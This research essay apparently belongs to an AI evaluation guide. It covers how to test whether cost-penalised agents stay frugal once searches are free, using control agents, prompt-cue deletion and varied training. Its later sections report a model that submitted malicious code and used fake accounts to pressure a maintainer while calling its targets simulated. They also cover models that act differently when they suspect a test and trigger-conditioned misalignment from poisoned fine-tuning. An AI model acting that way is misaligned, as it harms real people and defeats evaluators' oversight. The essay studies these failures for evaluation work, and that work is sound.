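A test with fixed weights measures what the agent already does when nothing is charged. Removing the charge and continuing to train measures how long the agent's restraint lasts once the reward works against it. In the running example, 20 searches earn more reward than 8 once nothing is charged, so training without the charge favours more searching whatever the agent had learned before. With enough of this training, the constant policy and the conditional policy would probably both end up near 20 searches, so a rise in spending wouldn't show that the original restraint was shallow. A brief round of retraining can still be useful as elicitation, to find out whether the agent is able to spend more.

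One study contains an accidental example of training with the penalty almost switched off. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, trained reasoning models on mathematics with a penalty that adjusts itself:

reward = r − λ × max(0, L/Lₜ − 1)

Here r is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, L is the response length, Lₜ is the target length and λ is the strength of the penalty. The reward cannot fall below −1, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whatever its length. With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ at 0.1, a right answer of 8,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9. The program raises λ when the average response is longer than the target and lowers it when the average is shorter.

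For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, λ peaked at around step 150 and was close to zero by about step 450. By then, responses to the training problems had shrunk from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, and they stayed at that length until the run ended at around step 500. This is some evidence that brevity can outlast the penalty that produced it, but it is weak because few steps remained and a model already getting the answers right in 2,000 tokens had little to gain from writing more.

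### Savings on tasks without a penalty

Several studies have measured penalty-trained models on tasks where resource use had no effect on any score. None compares the same environment with and without a penalty, so they don't provide a retention ratio. They do show how far reduced resource use can extend beyond the training tasks.

The best controlled comparison uses search agents that answer questions about images. Xu, Wei and colleagues (*TAR*, 2026) trained one agent on correct answers alone and another with a fixed deduction per tool call. Both started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same 4,856 questions. The researchers tested them on 4,236 questions from other sets. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the control agent searched on 95.5% of the questions and got 55.2% right, while the penalty-trained agent searched on 23.5% and got 50.2% right. The saving therefore carried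 over to new questions, even though the agents that searched more got more answers right.

The test couldn't have revealed whether this apparent frugality depended on cues from training. Xu and colleagues applied the deduction when they scored each attempt, and the test used the same search tools and the same kind of question as training, so any cues from the tools or the format were still present. Each agent could also make at most two rounds of searching before it answered, so the results show how often it decided to search but very little about how long it would have continued.

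The same study shows that a small penalty can greatly reduce searching. In tests of several kinds of penalty on a 9-billion-parameter model, even the weakest settings cut the search rate from 98.7% to between 33% and 47%. This happens partly because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts are all correct, and four of them lose 0.01 for searching. The rewards are 0.99 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the algorithm scores the attempts −1 and +1. A penalty of 0.10 would produce the same scores, so when every attempt is correct, the algorithm discourages searching almost as strongly with a small penalty as with one ten times larger.

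Penalties on reasoning length provide evidence from tasks that differ more from the training ones. In a short project, two researchers trained small reasoning models on about 2,400 mathematics problems and nothing else, with the following reward:

reward = correct × (1 − α × S(z))

The variable "correct" is 1 or 0, z is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct response to the same problem, and S is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. Because the comparison is with other correct attempts, there is no length at which the penalty stops. The model has no access to those attempts, so it can't work out the size of its penalty. The strongest training cut the output of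 Qwen3-4B to roughly 15% of its original length. In the run with α at 0.4, the model maintained its accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

The researchers then tried the models on tasks with no penalty. In one, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single error. Before training, Qwen3-4B went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

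The penalty-trained model could therefore still check every word, but it had become less likely to do so, even on a task unlike anything in its training. The extra tokens were useful, so this test is closer than most to an environment where nothing is charged. However, the result comes from about 100 attempts per model, and the drop is about 2.3 standard errors. The researchers also compared the model with itself before training, not with a model trained on the same problems without the penalty, so mathematics training alone might explain part of the change.

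The researchers did include such a control in a code-refactoring test. The model had to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the whole program. On two tasks, the success rate of the most heavily compressed model dropped sharply. It usually wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then it often stopped, leaving out code that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one needed an edit, the model's performance recovered completely. It had been skipping routine copying that the user had asked for, while still doing the work that required a decision. Token counts alone would not have revealed this difference.

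The penalty had less effect on other behaviour. On 100 requests from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a judge model compared answers from the penalty-trained model and the unpenalised control. Both had very similar rates of confident falsehoods, confusion, rude tone, and giving too much or too little information. The judge didn't see the reasoning, so the comparison measures the quality of the answers, not how much reasoning went into them. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, the penalty-trained models gave shorter refusals than the controls but refused about as often. They also became more likely to acknowledge a hint when it had led them to an answer, and their shorter responses explained at most part of that increase.

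Li and colleagues also report savings outside mathematics. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model used 62.7% fewer tokens on mathematics and 64.0% fewer on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the science and general-knowledge sets that the Kimi researchers also used. They describe this as a 60% cut that extends to coding and instruction following, but outside mathematics they give results only for those two sets. The 4-billion-parameter model saved less. It used 26.2% fewer tokens on mathematics and 19.8% fewer on the other sets with a target of 12,000 tokens, and 38.4% and 29.8% fewer with a target of 8,000. With both targets, its percentage saving on the other sets was about three quarters of its saving on mathematics.

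That fraction resembles a retention ratio, but it compares familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. No penalty applied during the mathematics tests or the others, because the model's weights were fixed in both. The baseline was the original model, with no control trained on correct answers alone. The extra tokens also weren't clearly useful, so giving them up is little evidence of restraint. On GPQA, the original small model got 17.2% right with 10,943 tokens per question, and the penalty-trained one got 22.7% right with 3,908.

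### Why the control agent is needed

An agent may leave a free resource alone for reasons that have nothing to do with a penalty. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven commercial agents a prepaid card with $5 on it as a thank-you present and told them to spend it on anything they liked. The paper was written for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the money was real. Seven agents refused, one stalled, and three gave the money to charity. Those that refused mentioned the safety of card details, suspected fraud, or said they had no needs or desires, but none objected to the cost.

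If the researchers had trained one of these agents with a cost penalty and then offered the card to that agent alone, its refusal would have looked like frugality that persisted outside training. If they had also offered the card to an untreated control, both agents would have refused, and the difference between them, the numerator of the retention ratio, would have been zero.

The gift is also a poor test of how agents behave when nothing is charged, because five dollars is a limited budget, the agents had no task that spending it would help, and several thought using the card might harm its owner. Small differences in the set-up also mattered. A ChatGPT agent chose a digital-rights charity when it had access to a security researcher's past conversations and a medical charity when it didn't. Claude Code found a draft of the paper in its working folder and guessed that it was part of an experiment.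 The control agent therefore needs the same tools, files, memory and surrounding software as the penalty-trained agent.

The control agent also needs the same amount of training as the penalized agent. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the 35-billion-parameter model searched on 67.0% of the test questions before reinforcement learning, and on 95.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The fixed deduction therefore appears to cut the search rate by 43.5 percentage points compared with the starting model, and by 72.0 points compared with the control agent.

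## Removing budget mentions and checking which cues remain

To turn a charged environment into a free one, the company has to at least delete the budget line from the prompt and switch off whatever enforces the allowance. If the research agent then goes from 8 searches to 17, either change could explain the rise. The company can separate their effects by testing all four combinations of a prompt with or without the budget line and a search tool with or without a limit.

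### Crossing the budget line with the limit

In a tighter variant of the running example, the budget line allows 10 searches, and the tool blocked the eleventh throughout training. The table shows how many searches four possible policies would complete per question.

| Policy | Line present, limit on | Line present, limit off | Line absent, limit on | Line absent, limit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
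| Makes 8 searches everywhere | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Makes 8 if it sees a budget line, otherwise 20 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Uses the whole stated allowance, or 20 if there is none | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Aims for 20 and stops only when the tool refuses | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Switching off the limit but keeping the budget line in the prompt reveals an agent that was relying on refusals, because its searches rise from 10 to 20. Lamb and colleagues tested their agents this way, by letting runs continue past the allowance. Deleting the line as well isolates the effect of the text, because the limit is off in both cases and any rise in searches must come from the change to the prompt. With both the line and the limit gone, only the policy that makes 8 searches everywhere still makes fewer than 20.

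Deleting the budget line but leaving the limit on can be misleading. The policy that responds to the budget line rises only from 8 searches to 10, where the limit stops it, and this could pass for frugality. This version is still a useful check on the set-up. Until the first refusal, the agent receives the same inputs with or without a limit, so its first ten searches should follow the same pattern in both cases. If they don't, something else probably differs, such as a tool description that mentions a quota. A refusal also gives the agent evidence that searches are limited, so the company can put several questions into one run and see whether the agent economises on later questions after a refusal on an earlier one.

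The control agent also goes through all four versions. In the original running example, the allowance is too large for either agent to reach, so the limit has no effect and the company only has to vary the line.

### Why deletion alone is ambiguous

Both agents saw a budget line in every training prompt, so a prompt without one is unfamiliar to them. Suppose the penalty-trained agent goes from 8 searches to 17 when the line is removed. It may have learned that the line indicates a charge. But its training may also have less effect in any unfamiliar prompt, so that it acts more like the original model. Testing the control agent on the same prompt doesn't distinguish these explanations, because that agent has no learned restraint to lose.

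The company can learn more by changing the prompt in other ways, with the limit off each time.

| Change to the prompt | Example | What it would mean if the agent returned to about 20 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the budget line with neutral text of equal length | "The archive holds letters, reports and maps from several countries." | A shorter prompt doesn't explain the rise |
| Replace it with an irrelevant counter | "Archive catalogue: volume 7 of 40." | A number in the same place isn't enough to keep the agent frugal |
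| State that the allowance is unlimited | "You may make unlimited searches." | The agent responds to the content of the line as well as its presence |
| State that use is free | "Searching costs nothing and affects nobody else." | The agent had assumed a price, or took the sentence as encouragement |
| Keep the budget line but delete another familiar line | Remove the instruction about answer format | Any unfamiliar prompt weakens the restraint |

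If the agent makes 17 searches with the line deleted, 17 with the neutral text and 9 with the catalogue number, it seems to search less whenever it sees something like a counter, even one unrelated to searching. If it makes 16 searches when only the instruction about answer format is deleted, most of the increase is probably due to the unfamiliar prompt. In both cases the restraint depends on cues, since the familiar prompt also accompanied penalties in training. But an agent that relies on counters will search too much where there are none, while one that relies on the familiar prompt may do so in almost any new setting.

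Telling an agent that searching is unlimited or free might encourage any agent to search more. If the control agent goes from 20 searches to 26 and the penalty-trained agent goes from 8 to 14, the statement probably just encouraged both, since each added 6. If the control agent stays at 20 and the penalty-trained agent rises to 19, the penalty-trained agent had probably been assuming that searches were penalized.

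### Restraint that comes from the prompt

An agent may also economise mainly because the prompt tells it to, not because of the penalty. An experiment on a different kind of restraint shows how strongly a prompt can affect behaviour. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), language models drove two tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel. One briefing told the model that its crew would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. A neutral briefing left morality out. Driving over an animal carried no penalty under either briefing, so the comparison resembles deleting the budget line with the limit off.

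Six of the models reasoned before they acted and gave usable results under both briefings. They drove over between 0.4% and 38.7% of the animals they met with the morality briefing, and between 84.6% and 100% with the neutral one. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 0.4% to 100%. Two models that can't reason before answering drove over most animals under either briefing. With reasoning turned off, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate under the morality briefing rose from 4.5% to 94.3%, so the instruction seems to have worked mainly by giving the model something to reason about.

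The models didn't learn this restraint from any penalty in the game, and it disappeared when a few words were removed from the prompt. The result isn't evidence about frugality, because avoiding an animal usually used fuel. It does show why the control agent has to receive the same budget text as the penalty-trained agent, since the text alone could account for the saving.

Brazilek and colleagues' briefing contained four bullet points about driving the tractor, left over from an earlier version of the game. None mentioned animals, although one stated that anything in the tractor's path except rocks "gets flattened" for free. Removing the whole section cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate under the morality briefing from 38.7% to 2.8%. To check whether the shorter prompt explained the drop, the researchers replaced the section with a block of the same length about topics such as the weather and the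 radio channel. The rate was 4.8%, so length wasn't the reason.

Changing one sentence at a time would have missed the effect. Deleting either of two sentences from the full briefing lowered the rate only to about 31%, a drop that could have been chance. Restoring any one of the four bullet points to the shortened briefing raised it only to between 5.5% and 8.3%. The budget text that Lamb and colleagues used also had several parts. An experimenter who deletes these parts separately might see little change each time and wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't depend on them, so the experiment also needs a test that deletes the whole block.

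### Removing a budget counter from a trained agent

Sun and colleagues removed budget information from trained search agents to test whether the agents could manage a search allowance without help. Their method, AnySearch, trains in two phases. During the first 100 steps, the allowance falls from five searches to one, with twenty steps at each level. On every turn, the agent sees a running count of its searches, and its prompt includes instructions to consider whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. The researchers call the counter and instructions together a scaffold.

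For the remaining 400 steps, they remove the scaffold and tell the agent only its total search allowance at the start. For each attempt, the training program draws an allowance of one to five searches, favouring those at which the agent has recently been least accurate. It soon draws one search about 30% of the time and five about 12% of the time.

The deletion test used a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The agent trained in two phases was the most accurate at every allowance, and restoring the scaffold at test time didn't help it. An agent that had the scaffold throughout training and lost it only for the test was noticeably less accurate, especially at low allowances. Of the trained agents, the one that never had a scaffold did worst overall.

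Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent trained with the scaffold throughout had come to rely on explicit budget information. That is plausible, but the scaffold also contained the instructions to weigh up each search, and losing those could have had the same effect. The prompt in every test still included the total allowance and a note that each search costs one unit of budget. The test therefore shows how an agent behaves without its running count, but not how it behaves without any mention of a budget.

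The test also measured accuracy, not spending. An agent that fails to track its allowance might use its only search on a poor query, or answer too early as if it had no searches left. Either mistake would lower accuracy without showing how many searches the agent would make if they were free. The result is some evidence that skill at using a budget can depend on a particular piece of text, which makes it more plausible that restraint could too.

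Another comparison in the same study provides half of a retention ratio. Sun and colleagues trained a control agent without the bonus for unused searches. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that combine several facts, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the bonus got 37.5% right, and the control got 34.8% right. The two agents produced 0.342 and 0.226 correct answers per search. Dividing accuracy by correct answers per search gives the average number of searches per question:

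- with the bonus: 0.375 / 0.342 = 1.10
- without the bonus: 0.348 / 0.226 = 1.54

The saving of 0.44 searches would be the denominator of the ratio. To find the numerator, the researchers would have to run the same two agents with no stated allowance and no limit. The saving is small, but the test set's roughly 12,000 questions are enough to measure it precisely.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBudget*, deleted more of the budget information, but for a different resource, the limited room for an agent's history of searches and results. Before loading a new result, the agent decides whether to replace parts of that history with a summary. The full prompt gives the history's current length, the new result's estimated length and the room that will remain. Without this information, the agent's answers overlapped less with the correct ones, across several context limits and numbers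 of questions.

This test left out the budget mention but still limited the agent's room. An agent that doesn't know how much room it has will probably summarise at the wrong times, whether or not it tends to be frugal. The score doesn't show whether it summarised more or less often. When the researchers gave the budget information to an agent that couldn't summarise, performance hardly improved, so a budget mention may have little effect on an agent that can't act on it.

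Along with the budget information, *ContextBudget* removed the prompt's instructions to summarise only when necessary and to summarise everything only when little room was left. Removing either instruction could have changed the agent's behaviour. Wu and colleagues also don't specify whether they retrained the agent without the budget information or removed it only for the test, and these would be different experiments.

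### Removing the budget during training

To test whether a trained agent's behaviour depends on some text in its prompt, the text has to be removed after training, because removing it during training changes what the agent learns. Suppose the company trains a new research agent with the charge of 0.02 per search but no budget line. This agent can't learn to economise only when it sees the line, because it never sees one. It would probably learn to make about 8 searches on prompts without a line, but this wouldn't show how the original agent behaves on those prompts.

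The second phase of AnySearch has the same effect. Sun and colleagues removed the counter but kept rewarding unused searches, so the agent had 400 steps to learn to economise without it. Developers can use changes like this to influence which cues an agent relies on. But good performance without the counter doesn't show that the agent would economise without a charge.

In *SeqRoute*, Xu, Zheng and Wang (2026) trained two versions of a router, a small neural network that decides which language model will answer each turn of a conversation. The router chooses between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion that costs ten times as much per token. Both versions receive a numerical summary of the conversation, but only one also receives the share of the session's budget that remains. During training, the reward is the estimated quality of the answers, minus 5 if the budget runs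 out.

The researchers could make either router spend less at test time by raising a price, λ. The table gives the average cost per session and, in brackets, the share of choices that went to the expensive model.

| λ | Router that saw its budget | Router that never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,275 (39.3%) | 3,891 (58.5%) |
| 0.0001 | 1,400 (5.6%) | 2,973 (35.6%) |
| 0.0005 | 921 (0.1%) | 1,762 (11.9%) |

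The router that never saw its budget became much cheaper as the price rose, from 3,891 to 1,762. This might look like frugality that doesn't need a budget cue, but λ played no part in training. The router applies it when it makes each choice, by picking the model with the highest value of

Q − λ × c

Here Q is the router's learned estimate of future reward and c is a fixed estimate of the model's cost, 188 for the cheap model and 2,000 for the expensive one. With λ at 0.0005, the rule deducts 0.094 for the cheap model and 1 for the expensive one, so the router picks the expensive model only if its Q is more than 0.906 higher. The network is the same at every value of λ, so the drop in cost from 3,891 to 1,762 comes from the deduction, not from anything the router learned about saving. Setting λ back to zero would return the cost to 3,891.

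A rule like this one could make an agent look frugal in an environment that is supposed to be free. An experimenter testing for frugality should therefore check for prices in the software around the agent as well as in its prompt.

The row with λ at zero shows more clearly what the routers learned. Showing them the budget in both training and testing lowered the average cost from 3,891 to 3,275, and the share of sessions that ran out of budget from 34.1% to 24.3%. Without that information, a router has no signal for when to save. The gap at the highest price is harder to interpret because a router that costs 921 has almost stopped choosing the expensive model, given that always using the cheap one costs 914.

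All three studies left the limit in force, so none tested an agent that had no stated budget and no limit. They therefore don't show whether agents stay frugal when nothing is charged.

### Cues that survive deletion

Deleting the sentence that states the allowance may leave other budget cues. In the AnySearch prompt, the total allowance appears in the opening instructions, while the charge of one unit per search appears in the description of the search tool. Deleting only the total would leave the charge and the word "budget" in place. A tool name such as "metered_search" or a usage figure in the tool's output would also be a cue.

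Features of a task can act as cues even if they don't mention cost. If the company charged for every search in training, then the tool's name, the layout of its results and the format of the questions all appeared alongside a charge. The company can test whether these features matter by renaming the tool, rearranging its results and asking for answers in a different form. It should make these changes separately and together, since an agent might economise as long as any one of several cues remains. It should also make the same changes when testing the control agent.

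Adding cues is a useful complement to deleting them. The company could give both agents a task unlike anything in training, such as planning a journey with free tools, and add the original budget line to half the prompts. Because the whole task would be unfamiliar, a missing line wouldn't stand out as it does in the archive task. If the line reduced the penalty-trained agent's tool use much more than the control agent's, that would be good evidence that penalised training had made the line a cue.

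An agent may also assume a price that the prompt never mentions, because many real search services charge for use and a language model has probably read about them. In HarvestBench, GPT-5.6 Sol steered around 99% of hay bales under the morality briefing, as if flattening them had a cost, although the briefing described it as free. In its messages, it often gave avoiding damage as the reason. By contrast, DeepSeek V3.1, under the neutral briefing, considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, then drove over a pig because "the briefing doesn't mention any penalty".

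In a free environment, a penalty-trained agent that assumes searches are charged might still make 8 searches, giving a retention ratio near one. This restraint fits the definition of stable frugality, but it might disappear as soon as the agent learned that searches were free. The company can check for this by using the plain statement that use is free, provided it compares the agent's response with the control agent's. It can also ask a copy of the agent, after a run, how much it thinks each search cost, though the answer may not match what influenced the agent while it was searching.

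### Suspicion of being tested

An agent may behave differently because it suspects a test. It could search less if it thinks the test rewards efficiency, or more if it thinks only the right answer counts. Suspicion can also act as a cue that searches are being charged for, because a program scored the research agent in every episode in which the company charged it for searches. An agent that recognises signs of scoring might therefore economise even when the environment contains no budget text.

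Brazilek and colleagues tested the effect of such information by adding it to the morality briefing. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 that the game was an evaluation, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19.0% to 10.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share fell from 7.5% to 5.8%, which could have been chance. When they told the models that the evaluation scored their treatment of animals, both shares fell below 1%. Because telling the models what the test measured had a much larger effect than telling them only that it was a test, a free environment should give no hint that the experimenter is counting searches.

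A model's stated reasons for its behaviour are weak evidence of whether suspicion caused it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

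Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for this belief. If the belief had caused the attacks, the model should have stopped when it had reason to think the people were real. But it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less prominent results.

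Anthropic had found a related pattern in an earlier group of incidents, in which Claude models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. When testing frugality, it would likewise be a mistake to discard every run in which the agent mentions a test, because an agent might write that its environment is artificial and still make as many searches as it would anywhere else.

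Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of the test. The same question would arise if a penalty-trained agent made 8 searches where searches were free, while noting that it was probably being evaluated.

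### Measuring suspicion

The easiest way to measure whether an agent suspects it is being tested is to count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, a simulation or a grader. This count misses suspicion that the agent doesn't write down. It can also produce a false link between suspicion and the number of searches, because a run with 20 searches usually contains more reasoning than a run with 8, and so more chances to mention a test. The company could reduce this problem by counting only mentions made before the first search.

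Alternatively, the company can pause a run at a fixed point and ask a copy of the agent how likely it is that someone is testing it. The original continues without seeing the question, since the question might make it suspicious. This method reveals beliefs the agent hasn't mentioned, but the replays of Mythos 5 show that an agent's answer to a direct question can conflict with its actions.

Another method is to check whether models can tell test runs from real ones. Souly and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* to see how realistic their testing software was, and none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish its records from real deployment data. The company could mix records from its free environment with records of ordinary use and ask both agents to sort them. If the agents get about half right, the test environment has no obvious cues that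 reveal it is a test.

An agent could score near half without trusting the environment, because if it suspected a test everywhere, it would label every record as a test and get half right. The company should therefore report how often each agent labels real records as tests, alongside its overall accuracy. The agent might also notice less when it reads a finished record than when it explores the environment itself. UK AISI says it is still working on measuring and reducing evaluation awareness, and notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which UK AISI's methods might not catch.

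To find out whether suspecting an evaluation changes how much an agent searches, the company can randomly choose some runs in which to tell the agent it is being evaluated and others in which to tell it that a customer needs the answer, leaving the prompts in the remaining runs unchanged. Because the assignment is random, question difficulty and run length can't explain a consistent difference in searches. Suppose the penalty-trained agent makes 8 searches when told about an evaluation and 16 when told about a customer, while the control agent makes 20 in both cases. The penalty-trained agent's restraint would then depend on how it understands the situation, even with every budget mention removed. If the statements make no difference, suspicion could still matter, because the agent may not have believed them.

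## Varying the surface features of penalised environments

Changing the test prompt can show that a trained agent's restraint depends on the budget line. But the company has to train more agents to find out whether the agent would have learned a different policy if its training environments had been more varied.

In the running example, the company could train two agents from the same starting model, both with a penalty of 0.02 per search. The narrow agent would see the same budget line, search tool and answer format in every training question, while the varied agent would see these details change from question to question. Each agent would have its own control agent, trained on the same prompts. The company would then test all four agents in the same environments, where searches carry no penalty.

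Suppose both penalty-trained agents make 8 searches in their charged environments, and both controls make 20 everywhere. In the free environments, the narrow agent makes 17 searches and the varied agent makes 11. Their retention ratios are 3/12 = 0.25 and 9/12 = 0.75. Since their training differed only in variety, this gap would be good evidence that the narrow agent relied on details of its training environments.

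The varied agent may learn more slowly, because it sees each version of the prompt less often. If it still makes 12 searches when the narrow agent is down to 8, the company should compare the two at points in training where they have cut their searches by the same amount. The test environments also have to be new to both agents. If the test used a tool name that only the varied agent had met in training, that agent might search less because the name was familiar. Training more agents with, say, 4 and 16 versions of each detail would show whether restraint keeps growing with variety or levels off.

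### CoinRun

The best-known evidence that this kind of variety matters comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still played well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end because it had learned to go right.

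An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the raw score is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Varying the layout of the levels hadn't prevented the failure, because the coin's position never changed. Similarly, training the research agent on questions about more subjects may not help if every question has the same budget line.

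Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the same idea in three small maze games, mixing in different shares of levels where the intended and unintended goals called for different behaviour. Ordinary training on random levels needed a share of about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third, so two per cent is not a general threshold. A language-model agent might need more or less than any of these shares, so the company should try several.

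### Which features to vary

The company can vary anything that accompanied the charge in training.

| Feature | Possible values | What the agent could learn if it never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the budget line | "You may make 25 searches"; "Search allowance: 25" | Economise after this sentence |
| Position of the line | Before the question; after it; in the tool's output | Economise when the prompt opens with a number |
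| Units | Searches; cents; share of the allowance left | Economise when something counts searches |
| Tool name | "archive_search"; "find_documents" | Economise with this tool |
| Task domain | Historical archive; product comparison; travel | Economise on history questions |
| Interface | Separate tool calls; Python code; a simulated website | Economise when using this format |
| Type of resource | Searches; program runs; questions to a stronger model | Economise on searches only |

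The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar list of tasks, states, tools and language. It warns that agents may overfit to surface patterns if their training environments are too alike.

The training program should draw each feature independently. If prices in cents only ever appeared on the simulated website, the agent could treat the two as a single cue. Seven features with four values each allow 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, far more than the company needs to write by hand. Some charged questions should have no budget line, or the agent could still learn to economise only when it sees one.

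The penalty should stay comparable across environments. A program run is not worth the same as a search, so the company could set the penalty for each tool to make the control agent's usual use total 0.40 per question, the same as 20 searches at 0.02 each. Otherwise some surface features would predict a higher penalty, and the agent would have a reason to pay attention to them.

Rewording the budget line is the easiest change, but it may have the least effect. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models trained to resist hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When the hint came before the answer options, the models resisted new wordings about as well as familiar ones. When it came after the options, the effect of the training faded for both new and familiar wordings. This suggests that position matters more than phrasing,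 though the comparison is limited because the training already included 51 templates.

A model may also respond more to a cue's wording than to its meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to confine a model's bad behaviour to prompts containing an invented marker. On one set of questions, the rate of bad behaviour was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.51 with one that mentioned quarantine (part of the marker's name), and 0.43 with one that mentioned a simulation. Prompts that negated the original instruction often triggered the behaviour too, although this varied widely between training runs. Similarly, a research agent might economise after reading "There is no search budget" because the sentence contains "budget". The company could include some such sentences in its tests.

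### Charging everywhere, or marking what is free

If the company varies the details while charging in every environment, it teaches the agent that charges are everywhere. Adding free environments would also make training more varied, but if a reliable marker shows which environments are free, the agent will learn to tell them from the charged ones.

The table gives the average rewards for the two policies from the running example. The constant policy always makes 8 searches. The conditional policy makes 8 with a budget line and 20 without one.

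| Environment | Constant policy | Conditional policy |
|---|---|---|
| Charged, budget line | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Charged, no budget line | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Free, budget line | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Free, no budget line | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The company could combine these environments, in equal shares, into several training sets.

| Training set | Constant policy | Conditional policy | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
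| Charged with a line | 0.64 | 0.64 | Neither |
| Charged with a line, charged without | 0.64 | 0.545 | Constant |
| Charged with a line, free without | 0.72 | 0.745 | Conditional |
| All four environments | 0.72 | 0.685 | Constant |

Training on all four environments favours the constant policy because the line no longer predicts the charge. The agent can't see which questions carry a charge, so on average this is the same as charging 0.01 per search on every question. But a smaller charge also gives the agent less reason to limit its searches, so it might settle at more than 8.

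No training set rewards the agent for searching less in a free environment when extra searches would help. Charging everywhere only stops the conditional policy from doing as well as the constant one. Whether the agent then searches less when nothing is charged depends on how it generalises. Other policies still tie with the constant one. For example, if the search tool is called "archive_search" in every training question, a policy that makes 8 searches with that tool and 20 with any other earns the same reward.

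In the game with apples and shields, Shah and colleagues wanted the agents' behaviour to depend on whether monsters were present, so mixing the two conditions was the right choice. When they lengthened the training episodes from 25 steps to 100, the agents also experienced the game without monsters and learned to switch to apples.

Models can pick up a marker that nobody intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to cooking. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat.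 Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% with ordinary prompts but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. If the company's free training questions happened to be shorter than its charged ones, the research agent could likewise use length to tell whether it was being charged.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to mention goblins, always under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The model then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in an average of 39.4% under other prompts. When the researchers repeated the training and added the original model's own answers, given with no system prompt, the rates were 62.7% and 4.0%. Examples from a single contrasting condition were enough to suppress the habit under many other prompts, so including even one kind of uncharged environment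 in training might limit an agent's frugality to charged environments.

The same study also shows that a behaviour can stay confined to its training prompt without any contrasting examples. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including concise reasoning, using 15 system prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state, the less the behaviour tended to spread to other prompts. The correlation averaged 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other, but varied between behaviours. An agent trained with an unusual system prompt might therefore economise only under that prompt, so the narrow and varied agents need prompts that are about equally ordinary.

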